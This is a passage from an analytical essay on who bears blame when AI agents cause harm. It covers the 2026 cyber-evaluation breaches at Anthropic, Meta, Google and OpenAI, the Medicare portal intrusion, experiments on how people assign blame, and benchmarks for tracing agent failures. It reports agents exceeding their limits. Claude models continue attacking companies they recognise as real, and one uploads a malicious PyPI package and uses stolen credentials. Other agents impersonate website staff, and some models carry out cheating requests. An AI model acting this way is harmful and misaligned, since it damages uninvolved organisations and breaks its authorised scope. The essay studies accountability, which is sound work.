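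The other inquiries had made less visible progress. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was looking into several AI companies, including OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote that several state attorneys general had "expressed interest" in the breach, which falls short of opening an investigation.

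A private lawsuit may also bring out the facts. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If a judge lets the case proceed, the group could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records.

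### Altman as the person to question

The senators all wrote to Altman, and some commentary has also focused on him personally. In July, Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the choices behind the breach "presumably landed on Altman's desk", but gave no evidence that they had. The August reports gave none either, since OpenAI referred only to its "leadership".

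Focusing on Altman has political advantages. He is famous, so his absence from a hearing makes news. Senators who disagree about regulation can still agree to question him. At the hearing, Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would help China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let such agents operate unchecked. Hawley wants to hold AI companies strictly liable, which puts him at odds with much of his own party. The focus on Altman also takes some attention off Congress, which has done little since a bipartisan Senate group recommended safeguards in 2024. This fits Weaver's account of blame avoidance.

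Senators still have good reasons to question Altman. Writing to the chief executive is an ordinary way to get answers from a company, because he can order his staff to produce them. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, and it does not presume that Altman was at fault. He can also answer for decisions that only a company's leaders can make, such as how much to spend on monitoring and whether anybody has the authority to delay a test that researchers want to run. If OpenAI never decided who could approve a restart, its leaders are responsible for that omission. Altman also publicly promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access, so senators can fairly ask whether he has done so.

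They would need to show more to blame him for the breach. By Thompson's standard, the warnings of May and June count against him if they reached him, or if he was responsible for a reporting system that kept them from him.

Altman may not know why the on-call staff thought a test could continue, or what the person who approved the 7 July restart checked beforehand. If he apologised for both at a hearing, the senators could be satisfied without learning the answers. His resignation wouldn't provide them either, or address the breaches that Anthropic and Meta have reported by their own agents. Hawley's letter was broader than his rhetoric. In it, he requested records of OpenAI's policies and of how the company had handled agents that misbehaved. Those records are more likely than Altman's testimony to show who made the decisions.

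## Contractor-run tests, the Medicare portal and blame between organisations

OpenAI ran the test behind the Hugging Face breach itself, so it had no contractor to blame. Anthropic, Meta and Google had a contractor in Irregular, an Israeli firm that checks AI models for security risks before release. In 2026 all three confirmed that their models had broken into outside companies during tests involving Irregular. OpenAI also had a case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach.

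Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. She argues that the breaches are therefore about how companies manage a supplier, rather than about what the models can do, as they would have been if unrelated. Her argument is partly right, but it leaves open how much of the blame belongs to the supplier.

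### An open connection and a name that was taken

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In these tests, a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its model, Claude, in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online.

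After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, at three organisations. In four of those runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

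The open connection explains how Claude got out, but only partly why it carried on. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped after working out that its target was real. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the research model's run, but less so of Opus 4.7's.

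### How each company told it

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and listed precautions that could have helped, such as testing the internet paths beforehand and watching the logs live. It said both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic committed to approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but didn't say whose fault the breaches were.

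Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, the day The Information reported it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The statement does not mention any checks that Meta made or missed. CTV News reported that Meta was still investigating. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that, according to an unnamed source, the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

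In May, Google's Gemini model guessed one company's password and used credentials it had found online to enter two others, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, after questions from the Journal. It said the breaches did not warrant disclosure because Gemini did no damage and stopped when it recognised that the systems were real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws, but these three companies had not invited the attempts.

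Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a "single evaluation scenario" and blames "human oversight" for the choice of name. But Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. All three may have shared the open connection, but the matching name explains only one of them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, similarly objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. He also complains that Irregular gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs, so outsiders can't check its account.

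Irregular said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had not commented, although Irregular had alerted it in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, which would be a respectable reason, but the public still believed for six more weeks that three AI companies were involved.

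### Who did what

| Task | Anthropic's tests | Meta's test | Google's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model | Anthropic, which also left off its usual safeguards | Meta | Google, which has not named the version |
| Built the environment | Irregular; Anthropic supplied the prompt | Irregular | Irregular |
| Set the network rules | Unclear: Anthropic cites a misunderstanding between the two companies | Irregular, according to Meta | Apparently Irregular, whose systems Google used |
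| Watched the run | Both could have, but neither noticed the open connection until July | Not covered in Meta's statement | Not disclosed; Irregular alerted Google in late July |
| Told the victims | Anthropic, which had reached two of the three by 30 July | Not covered in Meta's statement | Google, on a date it has not given |

Irregular says it "ensured" that the affected parties were notified but does not say who contacted them. The Record had reported that Irregular did not say in its post whether victims had been told, so Irregular may have added that sentence later.

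The row on watching the run matters most for blame but has the least information. Irregular argues that the breaches were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figures support this. With six bad runs among 141,006, somebody who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding one.

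That is a good excuse for not spotting the breaches in transcripts, but a poor one for leaving the connection open. An engineer can check for an open connection before a run by trying to load a public website from inside the test, which takes about a minute. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, called the eventual fix "actually very straightforward" in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

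However, Irregular gives some tests internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it. An engineer who finds that the website loads therefore cannot tell whether this is a mistake unless somebody has written down whether that test should have access.

### Why separate logs and contracts make it hard to assign blame

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), explains why this is harder when two organisations are involved. It distinguishes three levels of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect or change the whole system, which the report calls "unilateral reach". Under federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules and none has that reach. In open environments, agents operate on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

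Their framework is about agents from different organisations dealing with one another, so it fits these tests imperfectly, since the victims here were ordinary websites and company systems. But the agreements have a similar limit. As in the federated case, the client and contractor have an agreement, but it doesn't cover the outside companies the model can reach once it gets onto the internet.

The evidence is divided in the same way. Suppose a company finds that somebody copied its customer database at 14:05. Its server log shows the internet address the request came from, which belongs to a cloud provider. Only the testing contractor can match that address to a particular test. The contractor's client may have the model's transcript, which shows whether the model thought the company was fictional. If the contractor was testing models for four competing clients that afternoon, it can't simply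 hand over all its logs, because its contracts probably require it to keep each client's work secret. The victim isn't a party to any of those contracts and may not know they exist.

Irregular's contracts are not public, but its promised improvements suggest that the old arrangements were loose. It wants a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with clients, and a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing transcripts. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether a contractor that discovers a faulty setup months later can tell each client which of its runs used it. If Irregular had kept a record of which runs used each setup, each client could have started with a list of suspect runs.

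The discovery seems to have depended on one client's curiosity. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on the 27th. Irregular then seems to have warned the other clients, though neither company has described the order of events. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

A victim that notices the agents' activity can publish its own evidence. In October, agents in a test involving another contractor, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI then published its evidence in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

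### Whether a contractor's mistake excuses the client

The case for excusing the client is reasonable. A client hires a specialist because the specialist knows more about running such tests safely. Outside testers also need some independence, since a client that controlled every detail could bias the results in its favour. Irregular also made serious mistakes. It chose the name without finding the real website, and Lahav accepts that its isolation controls were not set up as intended.

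But checking that a network is closed does not affect a model's score, so a client can do it without compromising the tester's independence. Anthropic also took several of the decisions that made an open connection dangerous. It supplied models without their usual safeguards, which by its own account would have blocked this behaviour, and it told them they were offline without saying which systems were out of bounds. Irregular says the instructions in its scenario did include the target's internal addresses.

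Under Thompson's standard for executives, Anthropic's managers only needed to know that people sometimes configure networks wrongly, one of the most common mistakes in computing. They did not need to foresee that a fictional company would share its name with a real one. A client that gives a contractor a model capable of hacking has more reason to check the setup than one that gives it a payroll file.

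How much blame the client deserves depends on what the contractor told it. A client with a written assurance that the network was closed has a much better excuse than one that never asked. "Misunderstanding" could describe either case, so the public record isn't detailed enough to divide blame confidently between Anthropic and Irregular. It is even less detailed for Meta and Google, which have said little about their own checks.

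Lahav blamed time pressure as well as human error. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and even 2,000 in 72 hours would be about 28 an hour, around the clock. If the clients set those deadlines to suit their release dates, they share the blame for mistakes that the rush made likely, just as the retailer's head of customer service might share the blame for the duplicate refunds. But Irregular's managers accepted the deadlines, and they could have asked for more time or turned down the work.

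A contractor's error can therefore reduce the client's share of the blame, sometimes by a lot. But the client still has a duty to explain what happened and help put it right, because the victims had no say in choosing the contractor. British regulators took a similar view when they fined a TSB executive over the bank's management of a supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, so the quality of the two companies' own checks still matters.

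### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said its models were in "internal training and evaluation" when they entered Australian government sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. No contractor seems to have been involved, so OpenAI had only its own staff to consult, but it still took much longer than Anthropic to tell the victim.

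The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, which Services Australia runs. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

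| Date in Australia | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 5 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 4 |

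The 54 days are easier to excuse than the 29, because OpenAI couldn't report the breach before finding it in a review of billions of runs. But by 12 August its security team had the incident on file. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the victims three days after identifying its own incidents, and those three days included a weekend.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. A second-hand report, Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, lists authentication data among the material the agent retrieved. Either OpenAI later revised its findings or that report is wrong.

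### What Jason Kwon told the Sydney hearing

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman had declined to attend. Kwon apologised and called OpenAI's response "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

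Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone affected, which might explain the delay. He also said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which might explain why OpenAI didn't ring a minister.

Neither fully explains why OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Such inboxes are a normal place to report a "security vulnerability", as the email described it, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already used the flaw to get in. A call to Services Australia's head of cybersecurity would have been just as technical and much harder to miss.

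The hearing therefore showed that OpenAI accepted fault for the delay, but not who caused it. Kwon's "people" could be the security team, the lawyers or the executives. It is also unclear what facts OpenAI was still trying to establish during those 29 days, and whether anyone argued for telling Australia sooner.

Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies victims even when it has only partial information, and that it had recently told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That notification is better evidence of improvement than the apology, though it is only one case.

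### What the Australian government had to explain

Kwon told the committee that the Medicare hack was "not super-sophisticated". The remark is awkward coming from the agent's owner, but it is a fair criticism of the portal. If an agent that was only researching medical spending could run commands on the server without a password, a criminal might have done the same. Services Australia went 83 days without detecting the breach, then learned of it from OpenAI.

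It was also slow to handle the email. OpenAI's message arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and nobody noticed it until a "daily sweep" of the inbox on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Work to confirm the flaw began on Monday. Some caution was sensible, since an unexpected email about a hacked server could be a hoax. But the sender was a known company offering a briefing and evidence, and a phone call on Friday might have settled whether the message was real.

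The nine days it took for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office are harder to judge. Services Australia spent five of them confirming the flaw, and a government has good reason to repair a server before disclosing the flaw publicly. But the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute also waited nine days to be told, and they might have helped. The messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They may have been concerned about security, embarrassment or both.

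Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He had good grounds, since OpenAI had held the information for at least 29 days, but his complaint also drew attention away from the portal's security and the unread email. The committee could question Kwon about OpenAI's part, but he could not explain the government's. The timeline of events in Canberra became public only on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents.

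The government is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a law could have shortened the 29 days, but it could have shortened the nine days that followed only if it also required agencies to pass warnings on quickly.

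## Experiments on whom people blame

Most people who heard about the Medicare breach knew little about it beyond a prime minister's complaint and some news reports. Psychologists study judgements based on so little information by giving people a short account of an accident, called a vignette, and asking how much blame each party deserves. The answers show which accounts lead people to blame the operator, the machine or the company, but can't establish who was at fault. This is useful to know if one of those parties is writing the account.

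The results seem to conflict at first. People sometimes blame the AI more than the human and sometimes less, and in one experiment they seemed to blame a person less when AI was present.

### A hacked bank and a vague instruction

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. In the scenario, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each was to blame, how far each caused the losses and how well each could have foreseen them. The two ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame both heavily.

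About 160 people each read one of three versions, in all of which the AI broke into the accounts. Brown either told it to make money that way, asked it only to "generate money quickly", or merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. Another 160 people read versions with the roles reversed, in which the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Who did the hacking | What the other party contributed | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
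|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The human set the goal and the means | 87 | 47 |
| AI | The human set only the goal | 50 | 74 |
| AI | The human set neither | 49 | 73 |
| Human | The AI set the goal and the means | 87 | 57 |
| Human | The AI set only the goal | 94 | 26 |

People blamed Brown 37 points less when he left the method to the AI. Oddly, the blame hardly changed further when he asked for nothing and only talked about his plans. Perhaps people give some blame to any human in the story.

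The reversed versions show that people hold humans to a higher standard. The human got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI for the same part in the crime. A person who hacked the bank on the AI's orders got as much blame as one who ordered the AI to hack it, so following the AI's orders was a poor excuse. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the second was about seven years older on average, but age seems unlikely to explain gaps this large. The excuse might work better when the wrong is less obvious than robbing a bank. For example, an official who follows bad advice from a benefits system may not know that it is bad.

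Participants also rated Brown as much less able to foresee the losses when he set only the goal (42) than when he ordered the hacking (81). That seems fair for an ordinary user, but it would be too generous to an executive who gives agents a broad goal, since by Thompson's standard an executive should know what kinds of mistake are likely.

### When the driver and the car both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about a car with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to step in if the first made an error. Either could be a human or a machine. In the relevant versions, one was a human and the other a machine, and both missed their chance to avoid a pedestrian, who died. The Uber crash had the same structure, but two of the five studies date from 2017, before it happened.

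When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants. It was about 11 points in a study of 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who also read such articles. This last gap is too consistent to be chance, but too small to help much in predicting how a particular jury would divide the blame.

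The more interesting result may be that a machine got less blame when a human filled the other role. When machines filled both roles, each got a blame rating of 68. When a human replaced the second machine and made the same mistake, the first machine's rating fell to 57, even though it had behaved no better.

Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards carmakers, and argued for federal safety rules. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the driver but also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages. This suggests that jurors who have heard weeks of evidence can blame the driver more and still punish the company, though one verdict doesn't refute the prediction.

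People may also blame drivers for lapses of attention that automation encourages. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) argue that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay alert and take over at once. If they are right, the public would probably judge the employee with 400 refunds to approve harshly, at least until people learned that the employee had only 72 seconds for each one.

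### When the AI takes blame off a person

Elish's moral crumple zone is a human who absorbs blame for a machine. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, applied the term to the opposite case, in which an AI absorbs blame for a human. They recruited 113 students to chat by phone with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. Half the students used an ordinary messaging app, and the other half used one that suggested AI-written replies. The partner agreed readily in some conversations and followed a script of refusals in others.

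After a failed conversation, students with the ordinary app gave their partner 83.5 per cent of the responsibility, while students with the AI app gave theirs 64 per cent. Both groups assigned themselves about the same share, so the difference went to the AI, which got roughly 16 per cent on average. After successful conversations, students gave the AI almost no responsibility.

The partner had never used the suggested replies, so the AI had no part in the refusals, although the students may have suspected that it did. The design probably exaggerates the result. The shares had to total 100 per cent, and only students with the AI app had "AI" as a possible answer, so any points they gave the AI had to come from a person's share. There were also only 24 failed conversations with each app, after the researchers excluded 15 of the 113 conversations for unusual wording.

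Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the effect in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. In two vignette studies with 399 participants, people treated a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. People can infer less about a partner from a rude reply if software might have written it.

### Vague orders and dishonesty

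In these experiments, observers give a verdict. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) instead studied the people giving the orders. They showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each spot they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported a six every time earned 60.

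About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program. Of those who specified what it should report for each roll, about 75 per cent told it to be truthful. Of those who chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, about half chose the honest set. The last group only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

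The fall from 95 to 15 per cent needs careful interpretation, because Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who chose one of the dial's six settings other than full accuracy as cheating. Their findings held when they instead compared the numbers reported. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same.

The researchers think that a broad goal lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. This explanation is reasonable, but when they asked participants about their moral emotions, they found no clear pattern. The vagueness of the goal seems to matter more than whether a machine carries it out. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die-rolling task they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. People used human go-betweens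 in a similar way long before this. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to choose someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever gave away least. The paper also found that delegating to software can make people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss.

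The machines obeyed more often than humans did. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 60 per cent of these requests in a tax-evasion task and 95 per cent in the die-rolling task. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. A company that replaces its staff with AI agents may still lose some people who would have refused to cheat.

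These results are uncomfortable alongside those of the bank experiments, because instructions that gave a goal but no method produced the most cheating in one set of experiments and drew much less blame in the other. A manager who wants the benefits of rule-breaking therefore has a reason to set a target and ask no questions. However, neither project measured both effects in the same people, and most managers who set broad goals are just delegating. The retailer's head of customer service wanted claims settled in a day, but it would be unfair to infer that she wanted the checks skipped.

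### Developers, executives and teams of agents

In another version of the bank story, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. The company had either found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or never run the tests. Participants rated the company about as much of a cause as Brown when he had ordered the hacking, and about as much as the AI when he hadn't. They did not blame the company significantly more for ignoring the danger than for failing to test for it, which seems lenient towards a company that knew of the danger.

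Mentioning the developer reduced Brown's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Brown's fell most when he had set only the goal, even though the new version of that scenario also said he had left the system unsupervised. If real readers behave the same way, it matters a good deal whether a company's account of an accident includes its own decisions. The gaps in OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face breach left readers with fewer humans to consider.

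The hospital experiments in *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised conference abstract from 2026, come closer to the position of an executive. In them, 780 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They judged the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who had designed it and the hospital board that had commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 people, it made little difference whether the nurse had to approve each decision or could merely step in. Removing the nurse from the process changed the ratings of all three human parties, most of all the nurse's. The public may therefore care little about the distinction between approval and oversight, which companies and regulators put a lot of effort into drawing.

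The other 520 people read versions that also varied in how well the hospital had kept control of the system. Control was good if the system responded to the reasons its human supervisors would think decisive, and if its behaviour could be traced to at least one person who understood it. When control was poor, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse less. The effect on the board was modest, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

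So a board can't count on the nurse to take its share of the blame. But the hospital experiments varied how the hospital supervised the system, not what the board said afterwards, so they don't show whether an executive can avoid blame by saying "the algorithm decided". The closest evidence is the human who hacked a bank on an AI's orders and received 87 points of blame, but his position is very different from a typical executive's.

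There is less evidence on systems with several agents. *Placing Blame in Multi-agent Systems* (Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, 2022) analyses the concept of blame but reports no experiment. Carro and Lagnado did test a version of their scenario that split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had set only the goal, the split reduced his blame from 50 to 28, while the language model received 70 and the tool 79. When he had ordered the crime, he still received 93.

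A company might therefore make the person who set the goal look less blameworthy just by describing its system as a team of agents. But the revised story also gave more detail about how the software planned the hacking, which could explain part of the drop. The story also involved only two components of one system, far fewer than the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face breach.

### Why the results differ

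The humans' different duties explain much of the conflict. Brown had no obvious duty to supervise an AI assistant that millions of people use. The driver's job was to prevent the crash, so missing the pedestrian was itself a failure. People blame someone who seems to have had control and neglected to use it, which is sensible if the person really had that control.

Blame also depends on whether the human and the machine are involved in the same accident. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however hard the situation was for either. In that study, the human and the machine drove separate cars. A machine can therefore get more blame than a human when each drives alone, and less when they share a car.

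In the lifeboat task, a partner who keeps refusing looks unreasonable, but their intent is harder to judge if an AI may have suggested the refusals. The driver doesn't benefit from this doubt, because the car's software can't be the reason a person failed to brake. The suggested replies also stayed on the student's screen throughout the chat. That may have kept the AI in mind when the student assigned responsibility, though the experiment didn't test this separately.

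The wording could also have a large effect. In the goal-only version of the bank story, the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. A different writer could have said that the developer sold a system able to attack banks and that Brown set no limits on it. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. This gives some support to critics of the word "rogue", since a label that makes agents sound wilful could take attention off the people who set them up.

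An experiment could test these explanations with the refund case. Every participant would read about the same 90 duplicate payments. Some would learn that the employee had 72 seconds for each claim, some would read that the agents "decided" to pay, and some would see the operations manager on the list of people to rate. If the employee's blame fell sharply only when the manager appeared on the list, people would be blaming the employee mainly because the question left out the manager.

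### What public blame is good for

Vignettes have limits that a better story won't remove. The writer tells participants exactly who did what, while in real cases such as Amazon's outage that is what people dispute. Unlike jurors, participants have nothing at stake and nobody to argue with. Awad and colleagues point out that real accidents come with upsetting details and other people's opinions, and that the evidence on how well hypothetical judgements match real ones is mixed. Above all, the ratings measure participants' opinions, so a rating of 50 for Henry Brown doesn't mean that he was half at fault. Even if most people would blame a driver who had no realistic chance of stopping, that wouldn't show that the driver was at fault.

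Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, nevertheless think institutions should pay attention to whom the public blames. Their article is an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and reports no new data. They accept that an AI can't be morally responsible but argue that blaming one can still help show what went wrong. If people say they don't know how a system works, the problem may be a lack of explanation. If they say it overruled them, somebody may have given it too much authority, and if they call it unethical, it has violated a standard they care about.

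The second kind of complaint looks the most useful. If an employee says "I couldn't stop it", an investigator can check the claim by finding out who could have paused the queue. General outrage is a weaker guide because it may reflect the press coverage more than the system. The experiments show that people's blame can shift by 20 points or more when a story mentions another party or divides the software in two.

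Killoran and Park begin with a lawsuit that shows why companies don't always want people to blame the AI. Families of dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it had used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. The families say UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90 per cent of the time and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If that defence succeeds, the company will still have to explain what its reviewers did, including how much time they had for each case and how often they disagreed with the algorithm.

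## Tracing a failure to one agent, in benchmarks and in formal models

In the vignette experiments, blame depended heavily on how the story was told. Engineers want a more reliable method, such as a program that reads the log of a failed job and identifies the agent that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have measured how well AI models do it. Others have written formulas for dividing responsibility among several parties, and one pair of researchers claims to have proved that no division can work for some systems.

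### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of tracing a failure to one agent. A program gets the log of a failed run, in which one agent acts at each step, and must name the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors pass this test, the earliest one counts as the answer.

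The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. Researchers designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours between them deciding which agent and step had caused each failure.

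Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the same answers in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first decisive mistake it saw, and by repeatedly picking the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

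| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random choice | 20.6 | 11.6 |

Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but it then did worse than chance at finding the step. Even the best step score was barely above chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, which is partly why naming the agent is easier.

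The methods were more useful across many logs than on any single log, where they were unreliable. On Magentic-One's logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, so a developer could reasonably start repairs there.

### Better scores in 2026

Later methods have done much better than these early ones. In an October 2026 comparison, the highest step scores on Who&When came from EMFA, a method that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) developed in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards, mapping which steps used information from earlier ones. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves up to four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether correcting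 each one would have prevented the failure.

EMFA found the right step in 50 per cent of the short logs and 32.8 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. It named the right agent in 66.7 per cent of the short logs and 74.1 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. A rival method, CHIEF, named the right agent slightly more often on the short logs, in 68.8 per cent. Across all 184 failures, EMFA named the right agent in roughly 69 per cent and found the right step in 45 per cent.

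EMFA's lead over earlier methods is smaller than it looks in percentages. On the 58 logs from Magentic-One, its advantage of 3.45 points amounts to two logs. Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, the model that Zhang and colleagues had used in 2025, so the improvement since then came from the method. They also tested three newer open models, which did worse, but did not test any of the strongest commercial models of 2026.

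Other benchmarks give very different results. *ReCast* (2026) reports that one method found the right step in 84 per cent of cases on one benchmark but only 27 and 36 per cent on two parts of another. In *BLADE* (2026), a new method averaged 57.6 per cent over five sets of failures, some of which researchers had planted. Giving a model the whole log scored 52 per cent on the same sets, so they may be easier than Who&When, or the models may have improved. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that if the labelled errors tend to come early in the logs, a program can score well by guessing early steps. A fair test should therefore subtract the score that such guessing achieves.

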